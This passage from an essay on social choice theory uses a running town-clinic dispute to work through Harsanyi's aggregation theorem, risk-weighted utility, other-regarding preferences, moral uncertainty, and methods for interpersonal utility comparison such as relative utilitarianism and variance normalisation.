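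Whether this works depends on whether people can judge differences in welfare without thinking about risk. One proposal is to count just-noticeable differences in pleasure, but McCarthy objects that a wine connoisseur can distinguish many more wines than other people can, and those differences don't all matter equally. Another is to ask people how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, which assumes that welfare adds up over time. A more general method is to ask them directly whether swapping one life for another is a bigger improvement than some other swap. If their answers are firm and consistent but don't match their utilities, Sen's objection stands.

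McCarthy thinks the label matters less than the ranking, which the theorem fixes either way. The theorem also links risk to inequality, however this dispute ends. In the example above, the same square root makes a safe life better than a gamble and an equal society better than an unequal one. Given Harsanyi's premises and impartiality, someone who favours caution about a single person's welfare must also favour giving priority to the worse off.

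### Giving up independence

Buchak's theory of risk, introduced above as a response to Allais, blocks the argument at an earlier step. Under her theory, a gamble's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a toss between the full clinic and the untouched land is worth 0 + 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 to Ana, and the same to Ben. Both then prefer a mobile clinic with utility 0.5 to the toss, and Ana would give up the mobile clinic only for at least a 71% chance of the full one. Because they are no longer indifferent between Z and the toss, the Pareto principle no longer requires the council to place Z halfway between X and Y.

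This doesn't help Diamond, however. If the council uses Buchak's rule and counts X and Y as equally good, a toss between them can't improve on its worst outcome, so the toss is still exactly as good as X or Y.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, show what remains of Harsanyi's approach without any of the expected-utility axioms. They assume a single ranking of the prospects a person could face, which applies to everyone and so has interpersonal comparisons built in. They then place three conditions on the joint ranking:

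- It depends only on the prospect each person faces, and not on how one person's luck is tied to another's.
- When everyone is certain to share the same fate, it agrees with the ranking for one person.
- Swapping people's places in one branch of a gamble makes no difference.

These conditions fix the joint ranking completely. Suppose one of two people will have a good life and the other a bad one. Swapping their places if a coin lands tails does not change how good the outcome is, but it gives each person an even chance of the good life, so it is as good as a toss that gives both the good life or both the bad one. The joint ranking places that toss where one person would place an even chance of each life. In general, one society ranks above another exactly when it would be the better gamble for someone with an equal chance of having each person's life.

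If the ranking for one person satisfies the expected-utility axioms, this procedure gives Harsanyi's unweighted sum. With Buchak's rule it gives something else. McCarthy and colleagues take r(p) = p² and four people whose utilities are listed in order:

| Society | Utilities | Sum | Value under r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 5, 0, 1, 1 | 7 | 0.8125 |
| C | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
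| D | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 0.3125 |

A is better than B, but D is better than C. Moving from A to B changes the first two people's utilities in exactly the same way as moving from C to D, and neither move affects the other two people. No weighted sum with fixed weights can rank the four societies this way, because the unaffected people's utilities cancel out of each comparison. The Allais paradox has the same structure, with probabilities in place of people.

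The joint ranking is still a weighted sum as long as nobody changes places in the order from worst-off to best-off. For four people, the rule gives a weight of 7/16 to the worst-off person's utility, and 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16 to the others' in ascending order of utility. McCarthy and colleagues also prove that, within their framework, a sufficiently strong Pareto principle is essentially equivalent to independence. People who give up independence to avoid the sum therefore have to give up some of the Pareto principle as well.

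Their theorem doesn't cover the clinic dispute, though, because it assumes a single ranking of prospects for everyone, and Ana and Ben rank the same outcomes in opposite orders.

### Councils that nearly respect unanimity

Real councils sometimes override a unanimous preference, perhaps because they didn't notice it or because the gain looked too small to bother with. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, asks how far such a council's utilities can be from a weighted sum of people's utilities. He relaxes the Pareto principle by an amount ε, so that if everyone ranks x at least as high as y, the council's utility for x may be lower than its utility for y by at most ε. This lets the council satisfice. Nascimento proves that a council meets this condition if and only if its utilities are all within ε/2 of some weighted sum with no negative weights, plus a constant.

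Suppose the town could also turn the plot into a car park. Ana thinks this is as bad as leaving the plot untouched, and Ben thinks it is as bad as building the full clinic. The council gives Ana and Ben equal weight but adds a bonus of 0.05 for the small clinic because it likes compromises.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Council | Half of each, plus 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full clinic | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
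| Land untouched | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| Small clinic | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| Car park | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |

A gamble with a 75% chance of the full clinic, a 20% chance of untouched land and a 5% chance of the car park is worth 0.75 to Ana and 0.2 to Ben, the same as the small clinic, so both are indifferent between the two. The council assigns the gamble a utility of 0.475 and the small clinic 0.525. This gap of 0.05 is the council's largest departure from the Pareto principle, so ε is 0.05, and the weighted sum in the last column differs from the council's utilities by at most 0.025.

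Even so, the council ranks the small clinic first, while the sum ranks it below both extremes. Nascimento's bound guarantees the same ranking of two options only when their sums differ by more than ε, and here they differ by 0.025. A council that nearly respects unanimity will therefore follow the sum when the difference is large but may depart from it when the difference is small.

The size of ε also depends on the council's own scale, so it means little unless compared with the distance between the council's best and worst options. Once ε is as large as that distance, the condition excludes nothing. For example, the council that gave the small clinic 1 and both extremes 0 satisfies the condition when ε is 1, even though it rates the small clinic a full point above a gamble that both citizens prefer.

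Nascimento's result covers only one kind of imperfection, because it assumes that the citizens and the council all maximise expected utility exactly. He gives no bound for citizens who choose as Allais's subjects did, or for a council whose rankings form a cycle. McCarthy and colleagues partly address the first case. They show that if the ranking for one person breaks independence but is smooth enough to resemble expected utility for small changes, the joint ranking also resembles a sum of utilities for small changes. Their result still requires a settled ranking to start from, which the two Milwaukee agencies in Simon's study could not have supplied.

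## Does the sum still work when moral views are added instead of welfare?

Harsanyi's proof holds whatever the utilities measure. Philosophers usually read the result as a weighted sum of welfare, but adding Ana's and Ben's columns in the tables above gives a weighted sum of moral views. The two sums can rank the options very differently. Suppose the full clinic would be best for both Ana's and Ben's health, the small clinic second best and the untouched land worst. Then the full clinic has the greatest total welfare whatever positive weights the council uses, but it only tied with the untouched land in the equally weighted sum of moral views.

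The sums differ because Ben cares about something besides his own life. A self-regarding preference concerns what happens to the person who holds it, and an other-regarding preference concerns what happens to anyone or anything else. Economists often assume that people have only self-regarding preferences. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) calls utilities "self-centered" if each person's utility depends only on that person's own part of the outcome, and points out that real preferences need not be self-centered. Moral views aren't, so anyone who wants to unify them has to decide whether other-regarding preferences should count.

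### Double counting

Suppose the clinic has one appointment left. Dev would gain 12 units of welfare from it and Cleo 10, but Cleo has two friends who each value her treatment at 3. If the council adds up every preference, Cleo gets the appointment by 16 to 12, even though Dev needs it more, because more people care about her.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to sums of this kind in 1977. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) explains that he separated personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. A white applicant might favour a segregated law school because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thought utilitarianism appeals to people because it treats everyone's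 wishes equally, and he argued that external preferences corrupt that equality by making a person's chances depend partly on how much others like or respect them. He called this a form of double counting. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori 2026) attributes a similar point to the economist Paul Milgrom, who argued in 1993 that if one person cares about another's consumption, adding up both people's full preferences counts that consumption twice.

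H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Cleo's friends each have one set of preferences, like everyone else, and the council would be ignoring part of it. Chang thinks the charge of double counting begs the question, because it persuades only people who have already decided that the friends' wishes shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that he meant the phrase "double counting" to summarise his argument rather than to make it.

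Some of the friends' concern may belong in the sum even if only welfare counts. Sen distinguishes sympathy, where someone else's suffering makes one's own life go worse, from commitment, which rests on a moral or political belief. If Cleo's friends would lie awake worrying about her, the lost sleep would lower their own welfare. Ben's concern for the promise is a commitment. He might sleep well after the town broke it and still think the town had done wrong.

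### Can a filter be neutral?

Harsanyi also excluded some preferences from the sum. In an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he ruled out "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He argued that utilitarian ethics rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't create a duty to help that person hurt someone else. He also counted only people's personal preferences, not their moral ones. But he classed affection for family and friends as personal, so he would have counted the wishes of Cleo's friends, which Dworkin would have excluded.

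Robert Goodin calls such rules "input filters". Bernard Williams gave a well-known example of why a utilitarian might need one. A prejudiced majority finds the presence of a small minority disagreeable, and adding up everyone's preferences might favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare answered that no real majority hates intensely enough for this to happen. Chang replies that mild hatred is enough if the majority is large. If each of 100 people loses 1,000 units by being expelled and each member of the majority gains one unit, expulsion becomes the best option once the majority exceeds 100,000.

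Harsanyi's filter blocks this result, but he justifies it by appealing to utilitarianism's own commitment to goodwill. He also admitted that he knew of no clear general test for deciding which interests are legitimate.

Dworkin argued more generally that a utilitarian should not count a Nazi's political preferences. Utilitarianism holds that everyone's preferences count equally, the Nazi's political theory denies this, and a utilitarian can't be neutral between the two. As Chang points out, this argument would also exclude the political preferences of people who accept John Rawls's theory of justice, which is egalitarian but not utilitarian. It is also consistent to count a preference that rests on a false theory. A utilitarian can think Ben is wrong about promises, try to change his mind, and still count what he wants. The drawback is that she then recommends policies partly because people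 hold beliefs she thinks are mistaken.

In the clinic dispute, Ben's view isn't malicious, so it wouldn't be excluded as an antisocial preference. But if the council removes all moral preferences, only Ana's and Ben's welfare remains, and the council chooses the clinic without anyone answering Ben's argument. He could accept this procedure if he thought that promises matter only through their effects on people's lives, but he denies this.

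Chang keeps a version of Dworkin's filter and openly defends it on liberal grounds. This is more convincing than calling the filter a correction to the arithmetic, but it takes a moral side. Letting someone choose the filter is also risky in practice. The economist Manski warns that economists sometimes specify welfare functions to justify policies they already favour.

### Deferring to people about their own lives

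Mori considers whose life is at stake instead of judging whether a preference is good or bad. He describes each outcome as a list with one entry per person, such as how many hours of home nursing each person receives. Under his main condition, *individual sovereignty*, if two gambles differ only in one person's prospects, the joint ranking must agree with that person's ranking. A law that makes a car passenger wear a seatbelt against his will violates this condition. The passenger and society both want him to avoid injury, but society imposes more caution than he would choose.

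Mori also assumes that people don't care how their own luck is tied to other people's. If Ana and Ben were the two patients in Myerson's case, for example, Ana would have to be indifferent between the two coin tosses, although one cures both or neither and the other cures exactly one. She can be as generous to Ben as she likes, and she can care whether Ben and Cleo are treated alike, but she can't care about equality between herself and Ben. Peter Fishburn proved in 1965 that, for someone who maximises expected utility, this assumption holds if and only if

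a person's utility = a self-regarding part + an other-regarding part.

Mori's first theorem is that, given this assumption, a joint ranking that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms respects sovereignty if and only if it ranks options by a positively weighted sum of people's *self-regarding* utilities. People's moral views about each other can affect this sum only through the weights.

We can see why by moving from one outcome to another, changing one person's entry at a time. Sovereignty requires the joint ranking to preserve each person's indifference to how their outcomes are correlated with other people's, so the effect of changing Ana's entry on the joint utility can't depend on Ben's entry. Sovereignty also requires the joint ranking to match Ana's ranking of gambles that affect only her, so the effect must be a fixed multiple of the change in her self-regarding utility. Adding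 up these effects for everyone gives the weighted sum.

In his second theorem, Mori sets the weights using comparisons people already make between other people's interests, for instance when they give to one charity rather than another. Suppose Ana thinks an hour of nursing for herself is worth eight times as much as an hour for Ben, while Ben thinks Ana's hour is worth half as much as his own. Mori takes the geometric mean of the two ratios, √(8 × 1/2) = 2, so the council should count Ana's hour as worth twice Ben's.

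An ordinary average would be 4.25. But if the council used the value of Ben's hour relative to Ana's, the ratios would be 1/8 and 2, and their average of about 1.06 would put Ben slightly ahead. The geometric mean of these ratios is 1/2, which agrees with the first answer.

Mori proves that, with three or more people, the geometric mean is the only rule that satisfies three axioms:

- When only some people's outcomes are at stake, the joint ranking depends only on how everyone ranks outcomes for those people.
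- If everyone has the same ranking, the joint ranking is that ranking.
- It makes no difference who holds which ranking.

With only two people, the axioms allow averages other than the geometric mean. Once there is a third, Ana's weight relative to Ben's, multiplied by Ben's relative to Cleo's, must equal Ana's relative to Cleo's. Geometric means always satisfy this condition, but ordinary averages generally don't.

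The second theorem also assumes that everyone gives some positive weight to everyone else's self-regarding utility. This rules out malice, complete selfishness, and wanting other people to have what they don't want for themselves.

Even so, the weights can be unfair. Mori gives an example with three people, which fits a case where Ben and Cleo have quarrelled. The numbers are how much each person values an hour of nursing for each of the three:

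| Whose view | Ana's hour | Ben's hour | Cleo's hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Society (geometric mean) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The quarrel has halved Ben's and Cleo's weights. Both now count for less because someone dislikes them, which is close to Dworkin's complaint. Mori is seriously concerned that society would inherit people's prejudices about race, gender or class, and would favour people with many friends. He suggests that if his rule roughly describes how existing political systems weigh people's interests, this is a reason to have courts and constitutions that don't respond directly to people's preferences.

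The rule can also override a unanimous preference. Suppose the nurse could reorganise her rounds so that Ana loses 89 hours a year and Ben and Cleo gain 80 each, and that everyone values hours in proportion to their number. Ana, who counts everyone equally, values the change at −89 + 80 + 80 = +71. Ben values it at −89 + 80 + 10 = +1, and so does Cleo. All three favour the change, but the joint utility changes by −89 + 40 + 40 = −9, so the council must refuse. Mori accepts this violation of the Pareto principle, but refusing is an odd way to respect Ana's sovereignty, since she wants to give the hours away.

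Little follows from Mori's theorems about the clinic itself, because nobody's access to it can change while everyone else's stays the same. He discusses a similar problem with three people who must share three houses. Nobody can move without someone else moving too, so no two outcomes differ for one person alone, and sovereignty places no restriction on the joint ranking. With a fourth, empty house, people can move one at a time, and the weighted-sum result holds again. The choice between the full clinic, the small clinic and the untouched land is like the case with three houses. Most public moral disputes probably are too, since people who disagree about a law or a war must all live with the same outcome.

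### Sovereignty against unanimity

Sen showed in 1970 that even a very weak form of sovereignty can conflict with the Pareto principle, a result known as the liberal paradox. Sen and Williams describe a case in which at most one of two people, Mr A and Ms B, can read a certain book. Mr A would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Ms B read it. Ms B would like to read it, but would be even more pleased if Mr A had to.

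If Ms B decides what she reads, her reading the book is better than nobody reading it. If Mr A decides what he reads, nobody reading it is better than his reading it. But both prefer Mr A reading it to Ms B reading it, so the Pareto principle ranks his reading it above hers. The joint ranking is therefore a cycle, which no utility function can represent.

Mori avoids the conflict by giving up the Pareto principle. *The Ethical Mirror* (Eden and Piacquadio, 2025) keeps it and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, as Mori describes it, each person's utility is the sum of a self-regarding part, which depends on their own consumption, and an other-regarding part, which depends on how consumption is distributed across society. Any joint ranking that respects the Pareto principle must then depend almost entirely on the other-regarding part. For example, if people dislike inequality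 among strangers, the joint ranking must stay close to their attitude to inequality, and if they are paternalistic about other people's choices, it must be paternalistic too.

A seatbelt law shows how people's self-regarding preferences can be outweighed so completely. Suppose each person in a town of 10,001 loses 100 units from having to wear a seatbelt, but gains 1 unit for each other person who has to. Everyone gains 10,000 units from a universal law and loses 100, so everyone wants it, and the Pareto principle requires it whatever weights the council uses. But sovereignty implies that exempting any one person is an improvement. If the council exempts people one at a time until the law covers no one, sovereignty implies that the result is better than the universal law, which contradicts the Pareto principle.

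Chang argues that liberals can keep the Pareto principle if people can waive their rights. Mr A and Ms B could agree that he will read the book and she won't. Each person's right applies only if they choose to invoke it, so it never blocks something they both want. Chang accepts that his proposed joint rankings break some conditions that social choice theorists sometimes impose. His solution works well for the book, but it doesn't settle whether to build the clinic, because Ana and Ben rank the town's options in opposite orders and neither has a personal right to decide what happens to the land.

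### Treating moral views as hypotheses

Another approach gives weight to the moral views themselves, according to how likely each is to be true. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommend maximising *expected choiceworthiness*, where an option's choiceworthiness is a number for how strongly a moral theory favours it. If someone gives theory Tⱼ probability P(Tⱼ), and cⱼ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A under that theory, then

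expected choiceworthiness of A = P(T₁)c₁(A) + P(T₂)c₂(A) + … + P(Tₙ)cₙ(A).

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who wants to do the right thing with the money. The winner gives 40% probability to a theory on which donating to an effective malaria charity scores 1,000 and helping her family scores 10, and 60% to a theory on which the charity scores 40 and the family 60. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424 and the family's is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40, so she should donate, even though she thinks the theory that favours her family is more likely.

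This method is attractive because it takes account of what is at stake. People wear seatbelts even though they will probably not crash. Similarly, someone who thinks eating meat is probably acceptable might still avoid it because of a small chance that it is seriously wrong.

Stefan Riedener has derived a rule of this kind from premises like Harsanyi's. Moral theories replace the citizens, and the uncertain person's ranking replaces the council's. Her ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the theories' utilities.

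Each weight depends on the theory's probability and the size of its units, so comparing theories raises the same problem as comparing Ana's units with Ben's. The lottery winner's first theory would rank every option and gamble the same way if its scores were 1 and 0.01 instead of 1,000 and 10. But the charity would then have an expected choiceworthiness of 24.4 and the family about 36, so she should help her family. Some theories have no units. As Makins notes, the Ten Commandments don't specify how much worse it is to covet a neighbour's wife than to forget the Sabbath.

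A theory with high enough stakes can also determine the result even when it is almost certainly false. Philosophers call this swamping. Suppose Ben is 99% sure that keeping the promise is better by 10 units, but gives a 1% chance to a theory on which building the clinic is better by 2,000. Keeping the promise has an expected advantage of 9.9 units and building the clinic has one of 20, so on this calculation he should build it.

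Ben may well refuse to reason like this. His disagreement with Ana doesn't make either of them uncertain. If both are sure of their views, each maximises expected choiceworthiness by doing what they already wanted to do. A council that assigned each view a probability of 1/2 would be using a number that neither of them accepts. It couldn't get the probabilities by counting supporters either, because having nine times as many supporters doesn't make a view nine times as likely to be true.

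It is reasonable to think Ben should be less sure of himself when a thoughtful person like Ana disagrees, and he may admit that he could be wrong. But Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson hold that what people ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on how likely they think each theory is. On their view, if the promise binds the town, Ben's doubts don't make it right to break it. This doesn't help people who don't know what to think, but Ben has a definite view about the promise. He could also give Ana's view no credence and still accept the small clinic because she is a fellow citizen with an equal say. He would then be compromising with her, not hedging against the chance that he is wrong.

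Makins proposes that people ask how much they would want each option if a given theory were true, and use those answers instead of the theory's own numbers. This deals with swamping and with theories that lack units. Ben could then decide for himself how much influence a high-stakes theory should have. However, Ben and Ana would each be using their own desires, so the council would still have to decide how much each person's desires should count.

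## How can one person's values be weighed against another's?

Every sum in the previous sections depends on how Ana's units of utility convert into Ben's. Suppose the full clinic, X, has a utility of 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben, while the untouched land, Y, has a utility of 0 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben. The sum favours X by 1 to 0.8. But the size of Ben's unit is arbitrary, and if we halve it, all his numbers double and the sum favours Y by 1.6 to 1.

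In everyday life, people compare each other's gains without worrying about units. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) imagines having a ticket to a Mozart concert that he can't use and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. Adding up people's utilities requires this kind of comparison, between differences in utility. It doesn't require comparing levels, such as which friend is happier overall, because raising one friend's utility by 10 for every option adds 10 to every total and leaves the ranking of options unchanged. In his theory of justice, Rawls judges a society by how its worst-off members fare, which requires comparing levels instead.

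Ana's choices between gambles show how her own gains compare with each other, but they can't show how her gains compare with Ben's, because no gamble offers her Ben's gain as a prize. To solve this, Harsanyi imagined someone who does face such gambles.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi's observer ranks the town's options as if she had an equal chance of being anyone who lives there, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. The economist William Vickrey had suggested something similar in 1945, but his observer was uncertain only about her income and kept her own tastes. If Harsanyi's observer turns out to be Ben, she will have his weak heart and his view of promises. She therefore needs *extended preferences*, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and another person in another.

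Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, identifies four premises:

- *Rationality*: the observer's extended preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- *Equal chance*: she ranks the town's options as she would rank an equal chance of being each person under them.
- *Consideration of others*: if she were certain to be Ben, she would rank the options as Ben does.
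- *Uniformity*: all observers have the same extended preferences.

Every observer therefore ranks the options by the average of people's utilities. With a fixed population, this gives the same ranking as an unweighted sum.

The exchange rate depends on the fourth premise. Suppose Cleo and Dev each take the observer's role, and their extended preferences are as follows:

| Observer and option | Being Ana | Being Ben | Average |
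|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo: full clinic | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cleo: land untouched | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dev: full clinic | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dev: land untouched | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |

Both observers respect Ana's and Ben's rankings. But Cleo thinks Ana has more at stake and chooses the clinic, while Dev thinks Ben does and chooses to leave the land alone. Mongin shows that without uniformity, we are left with a theorem about "many impartial observers", each with her own sum.

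Harsanyi defends uniformity by arguing that people's tastes have causes. If Ben cares about the graves because of his genes, his education and his experience of life, anyone who shared all three would care about them too. Harsanyi writes a person's utility as V(A, R), where A is the person's situation, R lists the causes of their tastes, and V represents psychological laws that are the same for everybody. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm put the idea more boldly, claiming that the difference between two people's preferences disappears once whatever causes it is added to the things they have preferences about. Ana and Ben would then have the same deep preferences, and would disagree only because they have led different lives.

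Harsanyi admits that nobody knows much about V, and that people will make serious mistakes, especially about people from other cultures. He also describes a group who claim to love an esoteric kind of abstract art that doesn't move him, and he may have no way to tell whether their enjoyment is real. He thinks few moral and political decisions depend on comparisons this hard, but Ana may find it just as hard to judge how much a promise about graves matters to Ben.

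### Causes and objects

John Broome thinks the argument would fail even if psychologists knew V perfectly. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, considers someone whose taste for comfort over excitement grows with age. If c is the amount of comfort, e the amount of excitement and t the person's age, one function that represents these preferences is

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

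For a person with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U (using natural logarithms) rises from 3.77 at age 20 to 4.01 at age 80. Dividing U by t/100 gives a function that represents the same preferences as U at each age, but falls from 18.8 to 5.0 over the same period. Age determines which preferences the person has, but neither function shows whether they would like to be older.

V has the same defect. Suppose psychologists establish that ten years of tending graves makes people put promises to the dead above clinics. Ana can know this law as well as Ben does. She can use it to predict what she would want after those ten years, but not to determine whether it is worse to be Ben with the promise broken or Ana without a clinic. Broome uses himself as an example. He would rather be an academic, with an academic's tastes and pay, than a financial adviser with an adviser's tastes and pay,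 and he expects the adviser to have the opposite preference. He prefers his own life because he values knowledge, even though he knows that as an adviser he wouldn't value it as he does now.

Broome takes Harsanyi's second argument more seriously. If someone took on all of Ben's characteristics, nothing of their own personality would be left. That life would therefore be exactly as good for them as it is for Ben, whoever they are. Broome accepts this as a claim about what is good for people, but denies that their preferences must match it. The academic and the adviser could both be rational and well informed and still weigh knowledge and luxury differently. Broome doubts that every pair of lives has a correct ranking. He is sure that people can compare welfare in many cases, but thinks the comparisons must rest on something other than preferences.

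Mongin reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing preferences from predictions. He adapts a fable by La Fontaine in which a rich, worried banker and a poor, light-hearted shoemaker would each prefer the other's life. Both could predict exactly how satisfied each life would make the person living it and still want to swap. Mongin thinks an objective account of well-being could make comparisons uniform, but someone who had one would hardly need the observer.

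He also questions the assumption of equal chances. An observer who doesn't know who she will be need not think every possibility is equally likely. In Mongin's alternative version, each observer has her own probabilities of being each person, and these usually unequal probabilities become the weights in her sum.

If people's extended preferences differ, the town might try to combine them, but this is another aggregation problem. *Aggregating extended preferences* shows that combining them leads to a difficulty like the one Kenneth Arrow found with ordinary rankings. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, conclude that extended preferences make more sense than critics have supposed, but that they don't offer a promising way to compare people's welfare.

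The observer also seems to be asking the wrong question for a moral dispute. She considers how bad it would be to be Ben after the town has built on the plot, but Ben's objection isn't about his own life.

### Giving everyone the same range

Another approach, *relative utilitarianism*, doesn't require imagining other people's lives. It rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds up everyone's scores for each option. Ben can't gain influence by doubling his numbers, because the rescaling cancels the doubling.

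The rule breaks one of Arrow's conditions, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires the joint ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can always satisfy this condition while also producing a complete and transitive joint ranking, respecting unanimity and avoiding making one person a dictator. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, argue that any comparison of strength based on preferences has to break independence, because the only evidence that Ana strongly prefers X to Y comes from how she compares them with other things. They show that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's axioms.

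*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example that applies to the mobile clinic. Suppose Ana and Ben both rank the clinic between X and Y. If it is worth 0.05 to each of them, it seems the worst choice for the town, and if it is worth 0.95 to each, it seems the best. Arrow's condition requires the same joint ranking in both cases, because neither person's order has changed.

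Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, get the same rule by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. They measure the strength of a preference in probabilities. If Ana thinks option p is as good as a 70% chance of her favourite outcome and a 30% chance of her worst, and option q is as good as a 40% chance of her favourite and a 60% chance of her worst, she prefers p with a strength of 0.3. Under their axiom, if Ben prefers q with the same strength and everyone else is indifferent between them, p and q are equally good. In Harsanyi's formula, 0.3 times Ana's weight must then equal 0.3 times Ben's, so their weights are equal.

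The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the axiom. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that the axiom is a moral assumption. It treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, whether or not they do. They cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who thought such a postulate could rest only on ethics, not science.

### Which options set the scale?

Suppose X and Y tie, with utilities of (1, 0) and (0, 1) for Ana and Ben. Someone then proposes W, a rubbish tip on the plot. Ana cares only about getting a clinic, so she gives it 0, the same as leaving the land untouched. Ben thinks it is much worse than the clinic and gives it −1. His scale now runs from −1 to 1, so relative utilitarianism has to compress it:

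| Option | Ana | Ben, original scale | Ben, rescaled | Total after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: full clinic | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Y: land untouched | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W: rubbish tip | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The clinic now wins, although nobody wants the tip and nobody has changed their mind about X or Y. Anyone who can add proposals to the agenda can weaken an opponent by adding one the opponent hates. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that such reversals are a drawback. Ben could restore the tie by pretending to mind the tip no more than the clinic, so the rule also rewards lying.

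Peitler and Schlag treat the dependence on other options as useful context, and ask which context should count. They prove one theorem in which the options currently available (the menu) set each person's 0 and 1, and another in which all possible options do, available or not. Under the first rule, adding an option changes nothing if, for each person, the menu already contains some gamble that is exactly as good for them as the new option. The tip doesn't meet this condition because it is worse for Ben than anything else on the menu.

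An example from David Pearce counts heavily against scaling people's values by the available options alone. Four children would each get 1,001 toys under option x and 1,000 under option y. A fifth child would die under x and be cured under y. With only these two options, every child's scale runs from 0 to 1, and x wins by 4 to 1. With two options, the rule always amounts to a majority vote. If the other four children's scales also include possible outcomes in which they die, one extra toy might be worth 0.001 to each of them. Then x scores 4 and y scores nearly 5, so y wins.

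Majority voting can also produce cycles. Suppose Ana ranks three options A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

Using all possible options avoids both problems, but someone has to decide what is possible. Ben's view about the clinic counts for less when the list includes more options that he thinks are much worse. For example, if a rubbish tip counts as possible, the clinic beats the untouched land even when nobody has proposed a tip.

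Some cases have natural limits that can serve as the ends of a scale. Peitler and Schlag imagine a firm that can either charge students $20 and adults $35 or charge everyone $30. Economists usually measure the benefit to buyers as the amount they would have been willing to pay above the price. On this measure the single price is better, with a total of $82,500 against $71,250. Each group's benefit can instead be scored from 0, for no purchase, to 1, for a price equal to the cost of production. The single price then lowers the students' score from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to 0.33, so separate prices are better if the groups are equally large. Measuring in money gives more weight to the adults because they are willing to pay more.

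### Equalising variance

The range depends only on a person's best and worst options. Amartya Sen pointed out that other rules seem just as fair, such as setting the worst option to 0 and making each person's utilities add up to 1. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares several rules and recommends scaling each person's utilities to have the same variance (the average squared distance from their mean). The paper is mainly about uncertainty between moral theories, but the mathematics is the same for people.

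These rules can disagree about the town's original three options, which are worth 1, 0.75 and 0 to Ana and 0, 0.2 and 1 to Ben. Only comparisons within a row mean anything:

| What the rule makes equal | Full clinic | Small clinic | Land untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from worst to best | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Sum of utilities above the worst | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Distance from mean to best | 2.40 | 2.13 | 1.67 |
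| Variance | 2.35 | 2.23 | 2.31 |

The first rule produces a tie, the second leaves the land untouched, and the other two build the full clinic.

The paper rejects the second and third rules because they give unequal influence, for no apparent reason, to moral views that are mirror images of each other. For example, one view might rate most options as good and a few as disastrous, while another rates most as bad and a few as wonderful. The second rule favours one of these views and the third favours the other.

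The paper illustrates a different fault in the range rule with a woman called Sophie. She gives 1% credence to a theory that absolutely forbids lying, and 99% to a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Equalising the ranges makes one lie as bad as forcing ten billion people to live in agony. Under this rule, Sophie therefore shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

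The same thing can happen between people. Suppose Ben sorts ten options into five right ones, worth 1, and five wrong ones, worth 0. Ana gives one option 1, another 0, and the other eight about 0.5. The range rule gives their units equal weight, so Ben has far more influence over choices among Ana's eight middling options. Equalising variance makes Ana's unit worth about 2.2 of Ben's, which reduces the imbalance.

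However, variance depends on how people count the options. With X, Y and the rubbish tip as the options, equalising variance gives Ana 1.73 times Ben's weight. Listing ten nearly identical versions of the tip raises that to 2.15 times, whereas the range rule gives her twice his weight either way. The paper deals with this by weighting options by the probability of facing them, but this method requires one fixed set of probabilities for everyone, and people may disagree about those too.

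The paper argues for variance mainly because it gives each view an "equal say". The paper formalises this idea in two ways, and variance is the only rule that follows from reasonable assumptions in both. It calls this conclusion tentative. A forum post on related joint work, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, reports finding no clearly best method. It adds that every method that respects unanimity and avoids dictatorship is vulnerable to lying.

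### Comparisons as products of social evolution

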